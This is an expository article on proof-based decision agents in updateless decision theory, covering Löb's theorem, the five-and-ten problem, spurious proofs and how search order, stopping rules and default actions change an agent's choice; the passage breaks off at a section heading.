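# How search order and default actions decide what a proof-based agent does

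## How does an agent choose by searching for proofs, and how can a valid proof mislead it?

A proof-based agent is a computer program that chooses an action by searching for formal proofs about what follows from each available action. Decision theorists, who study how a rational agent should choose, use such programs as a simplified model of an agent that is part of the world it acts on. Most textbook models treat the agent as separate from the world. The agent supplies an action, the world returns an outcome, and the best action is the one with the best outcome. When the agent is part of the world, its action is also a fact about the world. If that world is a deterministic program, its code determines the action before anything runs, but the agent still has to compare that action with the ones it will not take.

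Proof-based agents are one formal model of updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai put forward in 2009. UDT says that an agent should pick the policy whose adoption by its algorithm makes the world go best. Because the algorithm will in fact adopt only one policy, the theory needs a way to determine what the world would be like under the others. Proof-based agents do this with logic, treating an action as leading to a payoff if they can prove that it does. Valid reasoning from true axioms never reaches a false conclusion, but a valid proof can still lead such an agent to choose $5 over $10. Whether it does depends on seemingly minor details, such as which payoffs the agent tries first and what it does when it finds no proof.

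### A program inside a program

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010), a post on the forum LessWrong, formalised an agent of this kind, building on ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Dai and Eliezer Yudkowsky. The world is a program U() that takes no input and returns a number, the payoff. U() calls another program, A(), the agent, whose output stands for an action. A() has access to the source code of both programs, including its own, which it can contain through a standard technique called quining. There is no randomness or hidden information. The task is to write A() so that U() returns as much as possible, for many different choices of U().

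Slepnev's example is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to take that box alone, and leaves the box empty if it expects the agent to take a second box, with $1,000 in it, as well. As a program, the predictor is just an extra call to A(), where output 1 means taking the closed box alone and output 2 means taking both:

```
U():
    box1 = 1,000
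    box2 = 0 if A() = 2, otherwise 1,000,000
    if A() = 2, return box1 + box2
    otherwise return box2
```

The agent searches for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences of the form "A()=a implies U()=u". When the search ends, it returns the a paired with the largest u it has found. Two such proofs are easy to find here. If A()=2, the code sets box2 to 0 and U() returns 1,000. If A()=1, U() returns 1,000,000. Neither proof requires examining the code of A(). The agent returns 1 and gets 1,000,000, even though one of the two sentences it relied on has a false premise, A()=2.

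Other agents of this family differ from Slepnev's in their details, and the details fit an outline with four blanks:

```
A():
    go through [SENTENCES] in [ORDER], looking for proofs
    when [STOPPING RULE] applies, return the action that the proofs favour
    if the search finds nothing to act on, return [DEFAULT ACTION]
```

The sentences are the claims the agent tries to prove, usually about which payoff an action leads to. The order includes both the utility order, in which the agent tries possible payoffs, and the proof enumeration order, in which it generates candidate proofs, for example shortest first. The stopping rule determines when the search ends, for example at the first proof of the right form or only when the agent runs out of time. The default action is what the agent does when it has no proof to act on.

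Slepnev specified the sentences and the stopping rule (search to the length limit, then act) but left the search order and default action open. When a commenter asked what the program does if it finds no proof, a reply in the thread guessed that it could output a random action, or perhaps zero. This specification is good enough for Newcomb's problem because the useful proofs are short and the agent compares everything it finds.

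### Proof, provability and Löb's theorem

The agents search for proofs in Peano Arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Its axioms cover zero, the step from each number to the next, addition and multiplication. PA also includes induction, by which a property holds of every natural number if it holds of 0 and, whenever it holds of a number, also holds of the next. PA can prove facts about numbers, such as 2+3=5. It can also prove facts about programs, because logicians can encode a program's run as a number, which makes "this program halts and returns 5" a sentence of arithmetic. If a program does halt and return 5, PA has a proof of this that traces the run step by step.

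PA is sound if everything it proves is true. So if PA proves "A() returns 5", then the agent A() returns 5 when someone runs it. Almost all mathematicians believe PA is sound, though PA cannot prove its own soundness.

□P means "P is provable in PA". For example, □(2+3=5) holds because PA proves 2+3=5. Proofs have number codes, just as program runs do, so □P is itself a sentence of arithmetic, and PA can prove statements about it. In particular, whenever PA proves P, it also proves □P, because checking a proof is mechanical.

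A search that has found no proof so far might still find one later, and no program can tell in general which sentences have proofs. A provability oracle is an idealised device that removes this uncertainty by returning "yes" if a sentence is provable and "no" if it is not. For 0=1 it returns "no" at once, whereas an ordinary search would run for ever. Slepnev (2011), in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, and Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, both give their agents such a device, so an agent finds a proof exactly when one exists.

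The last result needed here is Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955. Write □P for "P is provable in PA". The theorem states that if PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P. So PA proves □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway, even though, because PA is sound, □P → P is true for every P. For example, PA does not prove 0=1, so it does not prove "if 0=1 is provable, then 0=1". That conditional is equivalent to the claim that PA is consistent, so Gödel's result that PA cannot prove its own consistency is a special case of Löb's theorem.

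The proof uses Gödel's method of constructing self-referring sentences to build a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to "if L is provable, then P". Suppose PA also proves □P → P. We now reason inside PA.

1. Assume that L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then P" is provable too, since PA proves the two equivalent.
2. The fact that L is provable is itself provable, because a proof can be checked mechanically. Combining this with the previous line, P is provable.
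3. By the supposition □P → P, it follows that P.
4. So, with no assumption left standing, if L is provable, then P. But that is L itself, so PA has proved L.
5. Since PA has proved L, it also proves that L is provable, and together with "if L is provable, then P" this gives P.

Patrick LaVictoire wrote an introduction to the theorem for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where much of the work on proof-based agents took place. MIRI's *New report* (2015) reproduces his explanation that so many of the institute's papers cite this 1955 result because it shows the basic kind of self-reference involved when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe.

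The forum post *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* describes a deliberately foolish agent that can drink coffee, worth 1, or kill itself, worth −100. The agent ignores these payoffs. It kills itself if it can prove that it will, and drinks coffee otherwise. PA can prove from the agent's source code that if "the agent kills itself" is provable, then the agent kills itself. This is the premise of Löb's theorem, so PA also proves that the agent kills itself. The agent finds this proof and kills itself.

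### The five-and-ten problem

Nobody would write that rule on purpose. The five-and-ten problem shows the same rule turning up inside an agent that appears to compare payoffs sensibly. Someone offers the agent a $5 note or a $10 note, and money is all that counts. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties that arise when an agent is part of its environment, give the following pair of programs:

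```
U():
    if A() = 10, return 10
    if A() = 5, return 5

A():
    spend some time searching for proofs of sentences of the form
        "(A()=5 implies U()=x) and (A()=10 implies U()=y)"
        with x and y taken from 0, 5, 10
    if a proof turns up with x > y, return 5
    otherwise return 10
```

The template's sentences are here nine conjunctions, one for each pair of values of x and y. The search stops early only if it finds a proof of a conjunction in which x exceeds y, and the agent then takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10 by default. The three pairs that would lead it to take the $5 are x=5 with y=0, x=10 with y=0, and x=10 with y=5. Since U() equals the amount the agent takes, it seems obvious that no such proof can exist and that the agent will take the $10.

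Demski and Garrabrant show that the agent takes the $5 whenever its search is long enough. Their argument uses the sentence P, defined as "(A()=5 implies U()=5) and (A()=10 implies U()=0)".

1. Suppose that P is provable, that is, □P.
2. The agent's search then reaches a proof of a sentence with x greater than y, because 5 is greater than 0. Its code returns 5, so A()=5.
3. Given A()=5, the code of U() returns 5. So "A()=5 implies U()=5" is true.
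4. A program returns one value, so A()=10 is false. An implication with a false premise is true, so "A()=10 implies U()=0" is true.
5. Both halves of P therefore hold. So if P is provable, P is true: □P → P.
6. Everything up to this point uses only the code of the two programs and elementary logic, so PA can carry it out. PA proves □P → P.
7. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
8. The proof exists, so the agent finds it, returns 5 and gets $5.

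PA's proof of □P → P is harmless by itself. It only shows what the agent would do if it had a proof of P, and anyone who read the code would accept it. But by Löb's theorem, PA then proves P. P is true exactly when the agent takes the $5. If the agent returns 5, P is true by the reasoning above. If it returns 10, U() returns 10, so the half of P that pairs A()=10 with a payoff of 0 is false. The agent is therefore following the coffee-drinker's rule: if there is a proof that it takes the $5, it takes the $5.

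The argument assumes that the agent finds the proof, but □P sets no limit on a proof's length, and a real search has to stop somewhere. A provability oracle removes this problem by assumption. An ordinary program needs a version of Löb's theorem in which "provable" means "provable within a given length". *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) supplies one. The misleading proof cannot trace the agent's run step by step, because the run includes checking every candidate proof up to the limit, so the trace would be longer than any of them. The proof instead reasons about the code in general terms, so its length grows far more slowly than the limit. With a very short search, the agent finds no proof and takes the $10 by default. With a long enough search, it finds the misleading proof and takes the $5 instead, and searching even longer doesn't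 change that.

### Why the misleading sentence is true

The least natural step in the derivation is the one that makes "A()=10 implies U()=0" true. In PA, "p implies q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Mathematicians need this convention for general statements. For example, "if n is divisible by 4, then n is even" holds for every number n, so it must hold for 3, which is neither divisible by 4 nor even.

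One can also derive the conclusion without appealing to the convention. Suppose that A()=10. PA has already proved that A()=5, so 10=5. Subtracting 5 from both sides gives 5=0. Since U()=5, it follows that U()=0. Every step is correct. Multiplying both sides of 5=0 by a suitable number gives U()=10, U()=1,000,000, or any other value in the same way.

People use "if" differently when they make a choice. Someone who thinks "if I took the $10, I would have $10" is imagining an alternative, and the thought is not true merely because they end up with the $5. Benson-Tilsen observes that the agent's formula is meant to represent this kind of thought, but that logical implication need not match it. Slepnev illustrates the mismatch in the oracle model by noting that in a deterministic universe, it is true that a different choice would have made Santa appear, and that if the universe is computable,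 this is also provable. A spurious proof is a valid proof of "if I do a, the payoff is u" that succeeds only because the agent will not do a.

Soundness does not prevent this mistake, since it guarantees only that what the agent proves is true, and P is true. It does protect the agent's reasoning about the action it takes. Fallenstein (2013), in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism*, points out that when an agent acts on a proof that its action leads to some goal, the goal really follows, because the agent does take the action and so the premise of the implication is true. An agent that looks only for an action with a payoff of at least 7, and takes it once it has the proof, would not be misled into taking the $5. An agent that compares payoffs can be misled, because it also needs a payoff for the action it will reject, and any statement of the form "if the agent takes this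 action, it gets this payoff" is true when the agent does not take the action.

### How much depends on this particular agent?

The code treats the two notes differently, and Demski and Garrabrant admit that they "slightly cheated" here. When they posted the same material on LessWrong as *Decision Theory* (2018), several readers asked why Löb's theorem does not prove just as well that the agent takes the $10. The mirror image of P is "(A()=10 implies U()=10) and (A()=5 implies U()=0)", which is true exactly when the agent returns 10. To apply Löb's theorem, one would have to show that if this sentence is provable, the agent returns 10. But the agent returns 10 only if it finds no proof in favour of the $5, and PA cannot prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including P, so showing that P has no proof would show that PA is consistent. Eigil Rischel, one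 of the readers who had raised the question, worked this out in the thread.

The same asymmetry answers an objection in another forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*. The post questions the step from "P is provable" to "the agent takes the $5", because the agent might first find a proof that favours the $10 and act on it, and it cannot prove in advance that this will not happen. The objection is sound against an agent that acts on the first comparison it proves, in either direction. Benson-Tilsen's derivation concerns an agent that settles on a payoff for each action separately, and it marks the steps that need the same assumption. Benson-Tilsen notes that these steps cannot always go through, since otherwise the agent could prove by the same route that it takes the $10. They go through when the agent has enough information about the order of its own search. Demski and Garrabrant's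 agent does not need this information, because a proof that favours the $10 does not change its behaviour, and any proof that favours the $5, whichever comes first, has the same effect as a proof of P.

Ian Televan, commenting on the LessWrong version, argued, roughly, that the program is badly written. Its code does not maximise anything, so its failure to get the maximum is no surprise. Demski answered that the code looks reasonable to anyone who has not heard of spurious proofs, and that people had seriously proposed something like it. Fallenstein's note strengthens Demski's case. A realistic agent will rarely be able to find the best possible action, let alone prove that it is the best. A natural design gives the agent a fallback action and has it switch only if it can prove, within a time limit, that another action does better. Fallenstein calls such agents "meliorizers" and shows that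 they have the same flaw, with an example in which the fallback is worth 10 and the alternative 5. This is the same agent as in *Embedded Agency*, but here it follows from a sensible engineering motive.

An earlier example shows that a valid proof can mislead an agent even when a fallback rule isn't the cause. Slepnev (2012) credits Fallenstein with first noticing that spurious proofs threaten proof-based agents, and presents a program that demonstrates the problem in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. His agent receives a proof from outside and checks it. If the proof is valid and shows that some action is best, the agent takes that action. Otherwise it works on the problem by its own means. Action 1 yields 5 and any other action yields 10. The proof comes from a program Q(), which searches all possible proofs for one of a particular theorem: that action 1 leads to 5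 and any other action leads to at most 5. If Q() finds such a proof, the agent checks it, accepts it and takes action 1, which makes the theorem true. By Löb's theorem, the proof exists, so the agent accepts a valid proof and gets 5 instead of 10.

Q() is malicious by design, since it ignores every proof except the harmful one. Slepnev worried that a searcher nobody meant to be malicious could have the same effect.

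### Honest proofs beside the spurious one

In the five-and-ten problem, PA proves the correct payoff for each action, "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=10". Each follows in one line from the code of U(), without examining A(). PA also proves the spurious "A()=10 implies U()=0" and remains consistent. Since U() cannot return both 0 and 10, the two claims about the $10 together imply that the agent does not take it, which is true and provable in PA.

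So for Demski and Garrabrant's agent, three of the nine sentences are theorems. All three give the $5 its true value of 5, but they give the $10 values of 0, 5 and 10. Given enough time, the agent can prove the one with the right values. It does nothing with that proof, because its code only responds to a proof by taking the $5, and only if the proof gives the $5 a higher value than the $10.

Small changes to the agent's code change the outcome, even though the offer stays the same. If the two notes swap roles, so that the $5 is the default and a proof in favour of the $10 triggers action, the same Löbian argument leads the agent to take the $10. If the agent acts on the first comparison it proves in either direction, the outcome depends on the order in which it enumerates proofs, and with the shortest proofs first it takes the $10. If the agent follows the chicken rule, immediately taking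 any action it proves it will not take, then PA, if sound, never proves that the agent will not take the $10.

Demski remarked in the LessWrong thread that people who build theorem provers do not usually think about how the search order might affect which theorems are true. They treat the proofs as a fixed set that the program searches. But a proof-based agent's search is part of the code that the theorems are about, so changing the search order can change the agent's action, and with it the set of theorems.

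## What changes if the agent acts on the first proof it finds?

The stopping rule is part of the agent's code, so it affects which theorems the search can reach. Acting on the first proof of the right form saves a lot of time, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. But the agent then never reaches later proofs that might have corrected the one it acted on.

### Collecting every proof before choosing

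The agent in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* compares everything it has proved up to its length limit instead of stopping early. On Newcomb's problem, its two genuine proofs give 1,000,000 for action 1 and 1,000 for action 2, so it returns 1, provided that no other proof interferes. Interference is a concern because the agent doesn't return 2, which makes the sentence "A()=2 implies U()=u" true for every u, including 2,000,000.

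Slepnev replies that the agent must receive the largest payoff it finds a proof for. Suppose it found a proof of "A()=2 implies U()=2,000,000" and no proof of a larger payoff. It would then return 2, making the premise true, so U() would have to return 2,000,000. But U() returns 1,000 when A()=2, so if PA is sound, no such proof exists within the limit.

A commenter on the post drew a stronger conclusion, that the agent can prove only the two honest sentences of this form. Suppose the agent returns 1 but has also proved a second payoff for the action it rejects, say "A()=2 implies U()=0".

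1. The agent has also proved "A()=2 implies U()=1,000". U() cannot return both 0 and 1,000, so A()≠2.
2. Given A()≠2, the sentence "A()=2 implies U()=u" follows for every u, including 2,000,000.
3. The agent now has a promise of 2,000,000 for action 2 and only 1,000,000 for action 1, so it returns 2.
4. This contradicts the assumption that it returns 1.

Another reader asked why the agent can't go through this argument itself, conclude that it returns 1, derive A()≠2, and reach the contradiction again. The answer in the thread is that the argument assumes PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. PA can check the finitely many proofs the agent examines one at a time, but a record of the whole check is longer than any proof in it, so it exceeds the agent's limit.

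### Does the argument survive a finite search?

Steps 1 and 2 combine two old proofs into a new one, which must also fit within the limit. In an invented example, the limit is 10,000 symbols, the honest proof about action 2 takes 300, and joining the pieces takes 200. If the spurious proof takes 9,000 symbols, the combined proof takes 9,500, so the agent finds it and the argument works. If the spurious proof takes 9,800, the combined proof takes 10,300 and the agent never reaches it. So the argument doesn't rule out a second payoff whose proof nearly fills the limit.

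Step 3 requires a payoff larger than the best honest one. Slepnev's agent always has a larger payoff to try because it tries arbitrary values of u, but an agent that only tries payoffs from a finite list may not. If the largest payoff on its list is 1,000,000, step 3 produces a tie between the two actions. An agent that breaks the tie in favour of action 1 returns 1, as before, and there is no contradiction.

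So the commenter's conclusion, that each action has only one provable payoff, is not true in general. The agent still chooses well, because whatever action it takes, the sentence it acted on has a true premise, and so the action yields the largest u the agent found. The agent therefore gets at least the payoff in any non-spurious proof it found. In Newcomb's problem, the proof of "A()=1 implies U()=1,000,000" is enough by itself. A spurious proof that action 1 yields 0 would do no harm, because the agent acts on the largest payoff it has found.

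Besides the soundness of PA, this guarantee requires that the honest proof for the best action fit within the length limit and that the action's payoff be among those the agent tries. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent whose list of payoffs contains only 0 and 5 never looks for a proof that taking the $10 yields 10, so it takes the $5. An agent also takes the $5 if its length limit allows the proof about the $5 but not the one about the $10.

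### Tested and untested claims

A commenter on Slepnev's March 2012 post, *A model of UDT without proof limits*, proposed a quicker agent that stops as soon as it has proved one payoff for each action, then takes the action with the highest. The commenter argued that spurious proofs could not affect this agent because the claim about the action it takes must be true. Any spurious claim about another action must give a lower payoff, since otherwise the agent would have taken that action.

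Both observations are correct, and the agent can still take the $5. It may find proofs of "A()=5 implies U()=5" and "A()=10 implies U()=0", and so choose the $5 even though the $10 would actually pay more. When the commenter suggested that searching all proofs up to a large enough length would also find the honest ones, someone replied in agreement and added that the honest proofs "kill" the spurious ones. Fallenstein describes Slepnev's design as open to the five-and-ten problem. That is true if the agent settles on one payoff per action, but not if it keeps every proof and searches far enough to find the honest ones.

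The commenter mistakenly treats claims about the action an agent takes the same as claims about actions it doesn't take. If the agent does a, the claim "if I do a, the payoff is u" can be checked against the payoff it receives, and is true only if that payoff is u. If the agent does something else, the claim is true whatever u is, so the outcome can't refute it.

A claim about an action the agent never takes can be true and still mislead it, as an example from the comments on Slepnev's 2010 post shows. Suppose the agent replaces proof with a module that assigns probabilities to sentences, and the designer penalizes the module for giving probability to false ones. The agent gets 1,000 for action 1 and 5 for anything else. A harmful module gives 99% to "if the agent takes action 1, it gets 1" and 99% to "if the agent takes action 2, it gets 5". The agent takes action 2 and gets 5. Both sentences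 are then true, the first only because the agent didn't take action 1. The module therefore scores very well, even though the agent got 995 less than it could have.

An agent can avoid the problem by never relying on an untested claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described such an agent in a 2013 paper on agents that build successors like themselves. The agent takes an action a only if it has found a proof that a leads to a fixed goal G, so, as Fallenstein notes, it needs no claim about any other action.

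The five-and-ten problem illustrates why stopping at the first proof is safe for this agent. Let G be "U() is at least 7", and let the agent act on the first proof it finds of "A()=5 implies G" or "A()=10 implies G". If the proof about the $5 came first, the agent would return 5 and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. If PA is sound, this can't happen, and the proof about the $10 comes first. PA also proves "A()=5 implies G", because tracing the run gives a proof in PA that the agent does not take the $5. But that proof comes later in the order, after the agent has stopped.

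An agent that acts on the first proof it finds does not maximise. If G is "U() is at least 5", taking either note achieves the goal and each has a short, non-spurious proof, so the search order decides which note the agent takes. If G is "U() is at least 11", no proof exists, and the agent either searches forever or falls back on a default. Whoever sets the goal therefore has to know roughly what the agent can achieve. Trying goals one by one from the highest down removes that requirement, at least for some problems.

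### Acting on the first comparison

A quick maximiser has to compare actions, so it needs at least one untested claim about what an action is worth. Demski and Garrabrant consider an agent that looks for any proof of what both notes are worth and immediately takes the one proved to be worth more. Unlike their original agent, it can act on a proof that favours either note.

If the agent searches short proofs first, it takes the $10, because the genuine comparison needs only a few lines about the code of U(), while a spurious one needs a longer Löbian argument about the agent's own search. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this advantage depends on how U() is written. They replace it with a universe that provably gives the same payoff as U() for each action but is harder to predict. The genuine proof now has to work through the complicated code. The spurious proof can skip that code,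 because its claim about the $10 relies on the agent not taking the $10.

The following lengths are invented to show the effect:

| Universe | Honest comparison | Spurious comparison | Found first | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to read | 300 symbols | 4,000 symbols | honest | $10 |
| Same payoffs, hard to read | 60,000 symbols | 4,500 symbols | spurious | $5 |

The spurious proof is slightly longer in the second row because it still has to quote the longer program. An agent that collects every proof up to 100,000 symbols would take the $10 in both universes. If its limit were 50,000 symbols, it would take the $5 in the second universe, since the honest proof about the $10 would exceed the limit.

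Slepnev had described the same effect in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*. There, the hostile program Q() gives the agent a spurious proof in favour of action 1, which yields 5 instead of 10. Q() is a separate program because a proof cannot be long enough to contain statements about what the agent does when given that very proof, but it can refer to the output of a short program that finds it.

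Slepnev then adds a long computation to the branch of U() that returns 10. The proof that action 2 is best has to follow this computation, but the spurious proof for action 1 can ignore it, so its length stays about the same. A designer might innocently have the agent look first at actions that are likely to have shorter proofs, and it would then start with the wrong one. If the long branch returned 0 instead of 10, the same shortcut could lead the agent to the correct action for a bad reason.

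It's less clear whether an agent that accepts either comparison would find a short spurious proof. It might find a genuine one first, which blocks the Löbian step from "provable" to "acted on". Q() avoids this problem because, as Vladimir Nesov put it in the comments, it differs from a normal search only in rejecting natural proofs.

The LessWrong user orthonormal asked whether someone could write a universe where an agent that searches proofs by length is guaranteed to find a spurious one first. Slepnev didn't know. Another user, gRR, tried several universes that themselves search for proofs about the agent. Slepnev objected that in an early version the agent could find a different proof first. A later version avoided this problem, but gRR noticed that its universe would give 5 for action 1 and 0 for everything else no matter which agent was playing, so taking action 1 is correct there.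 The thread produced no construction that Slepnev accepted, and Demski and Garrabrant state the general pattern without deriving it for this agent. Their argument does show that being short doesn't keep a proof from being spurious, but it doesn't establish the 4,500 in the table.

### Stopping early and then checking

Collecting every proof avoids the problem if the length limit is high enough, but nothing in the universe program determines that limit. In *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, Slepnev calls it "a magic constant in the code". In the invented example above, 100,000 symbols are enough and 50,000 are not, and a programmer would have to work through the problem to find that out. An ordinary program can't solve this by searching without a limit, because it has to stop at some point and may stop at a spurious proof before it reaches an honest one.

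*A model of UDT without proof limits* lets the agent set the limit for itself. The agent works in three steps:

1. It searches for proofs of "A()=a implies U()=u" until it has at least one for every action a.
2. It takes the length L of the longest proof it found and searches all proofs shorter than 10^L for one of "A()≠a". If it finds one, it returns that a.
3. Otherwise, it returns the action with the best payoff from step 1.

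Step 2 is a version of the chicken rule. Suppose that in the five-and-ten problem, step 1 finds the spurious proof that taking the $10 leads to 0. This proof is probably at least as long as U()'s source code, since it has to state what it is proving. So in a problem this simple, the proofs shorter than 10^L include the honest proof that taking the $10 leads to 10. Together, the two proofs show that the agent does not take the $10. The agent finds this combined proof in step 2 and takes the $10, so PA has proved something false. If PA is sound, step 1 therefore never finds the spurious proof.

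This argument rules out the 4,500-symbol spurious proof for the hard-to-read universe in the table. Combined with the honest proof of 60,000 symbols, the spurious proof would give a proof that the agent does not take the $10, with a length of roughly 65,000 symbols, far less than 10^4,500. The agent therefore continues step 1 until it finds the honest proof. Step 2 does more than check proofs the agent already has. Because it is part of the agent's code, it changes what PA can prove about the agent and makes short spurious proofs impossible. Nesov described the agent as taking the first argument it comes across and then defending it "against any close competition".

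A commenter suggested that the check search only up to L+1, reasoning that this would catch any spurious proof that first establishes "A()≠a" and then derives an arbitrary payoff from it, and asked whether anyone knew of a spurious proof that worked differently. Slepnev agreed that L+1 should work in practice, and said that the faster growth was mainly for reassurance and to make it easier to prove things about the agent. Another reply defended the larger margin because, with L+1, two conflicting claims about the same action could have proofs of length L and L+10, and a ten-symbol difference is a poor reason to call one claim natural and the other spurious.

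No computer could search 10^L proofs for any realistic L, and the method also has theoretical limits. If some action has no provable payoff, step 1 never ends. Slepnev notes that the agent will also fail where spurious proofs are exponentially shorter than honest ones. A universe's honest proofs can easily be that long, because a few lines of code can start a computation with more than 10^L steps. The hard part is again to show that a short spurious proof exists too. Slepnev had not found such a case but expected that someone could construct one.

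He also accepts that his proof of correctness depends on how the universe is written and may break if someone substitutes a logically equivalent program. He does not consider this a defect, because two programs without inputs are logically equivalent whenever they return the same value, and universes that return the same value may still pose different decision problems. This is a fair answer to that kind of equivalence, but it does not cover Demski and Garrabrant's universe, which returns the same value as the original for every action and so poses the same problem in harder code. In that universe, the agent has to rely on its margin of 10^L.

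### Can proof length tell honest claims from spurious ones?

All of these designs use proof length as a sign of whether a proof is genuine or spurious. One reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed making this an explicit criterion, under which "P implies Q" is spurious if the shortest way to prove it is to prove that P is false or that Q is true regardless. By this test, "if I take the $10, I get $0" is spurious if "I don't take the $10" has a shorter proof than the implication does.

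A reply in the thread objected that someone could alter the formal system to make some proofs longer than others, and so lead the criterion into a Löbian trap. For example, suppose PA required every proof step involving multiplication to be written out a thousand times. The new system would have the same theorems as PA, and anything true of the five-and-ten problem would still be true. But legitimate proofs that need multiplication would be much longer, while spurious proofs that avoid it would be unchanged, so the criterion could give a different verdict on the same sentence. The reply concluded that any proof of correct behaviour would have to depend on the details of the proof enumeration order, which nobody knew how to discuss formally. According to a comment on *Rational vs. real utilities in the cousin_it-Nesov model of UDT*, a forum post on the oracle agent, the oracle version came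 about mostly because its inventors wanted an algorithm with no arbitrary time limit.

A later post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, responds to a conjecture by Garrabrant and gives a case in which the misleading sentence has a proof and the honest one has none. Both programs need a provability oracle:

```
U():
    if A() = 1:
        if PA is consistent, return 10
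        otherwise return 0
    otherwise return 5

A():
    if PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10", return 1
    otherwise return 2
```

PA is consistent, so the code of U() offers 10 for action 1. Yet PA proves that action 1 leads to 0:

1. Suppose that A()=1. By the agent's code, PA proves "A()=1 implies U()=10".
2. The agent returns 1 whenever such a proof exists, and PA can verify this from the code. So PA also proves A()=1, and therefore U()=10.
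3. U() returns 10 only if PA is consistent, so PA proves its own consistency.
4. By Gödel's theorem, only an inconsistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. So PA is inconsistent, and U() returns 0.

PA can carry out all four steps, so it proves "A()=1 implies U()=0". It does not prove "A()=1 implies U()=10", because the agent would then return 1 and the same steps would make PA inconsistent. The agent returns 2 and gets 5. A longer search or a different order of proofs would not help, because PA has no proof of "A()=1 implies U()=10".

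## Which orders of trying utilities guarantee the best action?

For an agent with a provability oracle, proof length doesn't matter, so the only part of the search order that does is the order in which the agent tries utilities. Benson-Tilsen's report works out what such an agent does under every utility order in a simple class of universes. It also claims that only one kind of order always leads to the best action, but this claim is slightly too strong.

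### One stored payoff per action

The agent chooses among finitely many numbered actions. Each action has its own list of possible payoffs, in a fixed order.

```
A():
    for each action a:
        for each payoff u on the list for a, in order:
            if PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u":
                store (a, u) and go to the next action
    return the action with the largest stored payoff
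        (in a tie, the action with the highest number)
```

The agent stops searching at the first provable payoff for each action, so it never compares two claims about the same action. The five-and-ten problem threatens this design. The agent in *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* also looks for one payoff per action, but its description doesn't specify which payoff it tries first. The order doesn't matter there because the agent follows the chicken rule, which ensures that each action has only one provable payoff. Benson-Tilsen removes the rule to see how the search order affects the agent's choice.

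The universe must give the same payoff to any two agents that take the same action, so the "true payoff" of an action the agent rejects is what another agent would get for taking it. The universe must also be transparent, meaning that for every action a with true payoff u, PA proves "A()=a implies U()=u". The agent therefore always finds at least one proof per action and needs no default. The lists can be infinitely long, because the agent reaches the true payoff after finitely many questions. Benson-Tilsen gives the universe a stronger oracle than the agent's, so that U() can return 0 for an agent that never halts.

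The five-and-ten problem and Slepnev's version of Newcomb's problem meet both conditions. The universe that gives utility 10 for action 1 only if PA is consistent is not transparent.

Since the payoff in such universes depends only on the action, the agent could choose more easily by evaluating, for each action a, a program that returns a in its own place. This would give the right value for every action. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges this but keeps the self-referential version because the aim is to understand agents that can, for example, recognise copies of themselves by deduction, and such agents have to reason about what follows from their own output.

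### Which steps depend on the order?

Benson-Tilsen writes out the spurious argument for an agent that settles on one payoff per action and marks two of the steps, here 2 and 4:

1. From the code of U(), PA proves "A()=5 implies U()=5". PA also proves that this sentence is provable.
2. So the agent finds that proof and stores 5 for the $5.
3. Suppose that PA proves A()=5. Then it also proves A()≠10, and therefore "A()=10 implies U()=0".
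4. So the agent finds that proof and stores 0 for the $10.
5. Comparing 5 with 0, the agent takes the $5.
6. PA has now shown that if A()=5 is provable, then A()=5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves A()=5, and the agent takes the $5.

The marked steps infer from the existence of a proof that the agent finds it. Step 4 is the more doubtful one. Under the supposition in step 3, PA proves "A()=10 implies U()=u" for every u, so the agent might store a payoff of 10 for taking the $10. Step 4 needs PA to prove that the agent would reach "A()=10 implies U()=0" before the same claim with any other payoff. The agent therefore has to know its own search order, and Benson-Tilsen calls this kind of self-knowledge dangerous.

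With an ordinary search, PA would have to prove facts about which of many proofs comes first, and those facts depend on how the proofs are encoded. With an oracle, the order is written into the agent's code as a list of payoffs. PA can prove step 4 from the code if the list for the $10 starts with 0, but step 4 is false if the list starts with 10, because the agent would store 10. Slepnev's malicious proof searcher is an extreme case of a known order, since its code accepts only proofs of one sentence.

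Step 2 also depends on the order. PA proves the honest claim about the $5, but it cannot rule out that the agent stores something else for the $5, because it cannot prove its own consistency. If the list for the $5 starts with 5 or 10, this doesn't matter, because the stored value is larger than 0 either way. If the list starts with 0, the agent might store 0 for both notes, in which case the tie rule decides.

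The mirror-image argument for taking the $10 cannot also succeed. When both lists start with 0, a tie at 0 is possible in each argument, and exactly one of them succeeds under the tie rule.

### Only two payoffs per action matter

Most of the order of payoffs on an action's list has no effect, because the agent stores either the first payoff on the list or the action's true payoff (Lemma 4.1 in the report).

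The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent stores a payoff v for action a, and v isn't the true payoff u.

1. PA proves "A()=a implies U()=v", since the agent stored v. By transparency, PA also proves "A()=a implies U()=u".
2. U() cannot return both v and u, so PA proves A()≠a.
3. Given A()≠a, PA proves "A()=a implies U()=w" for every payoff w, including the first one on the list.
4. The oracle therefore said "yes" to the agent's first question about a, and the agent stopped there. So v is the first payoff on the list.

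PA can carry out this argument itself, for any particular action, which the later proofs rely on.

Suppose the agent tries payoffs for the $10 in the order 0, 5, 10. It may store 0 or 10, but never 5. The claim that taking the $10 yields 5 is provable only if the agent provably doesn't take the $10, and then the claim that it yields 0 is also provable and the agent tries it first. Three possible payoffs give 6 orders for each note and 36 combinations for the two notes. The lemma reduces these to 9 cases, one for each pair of first payoffs.

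### Domination and safety

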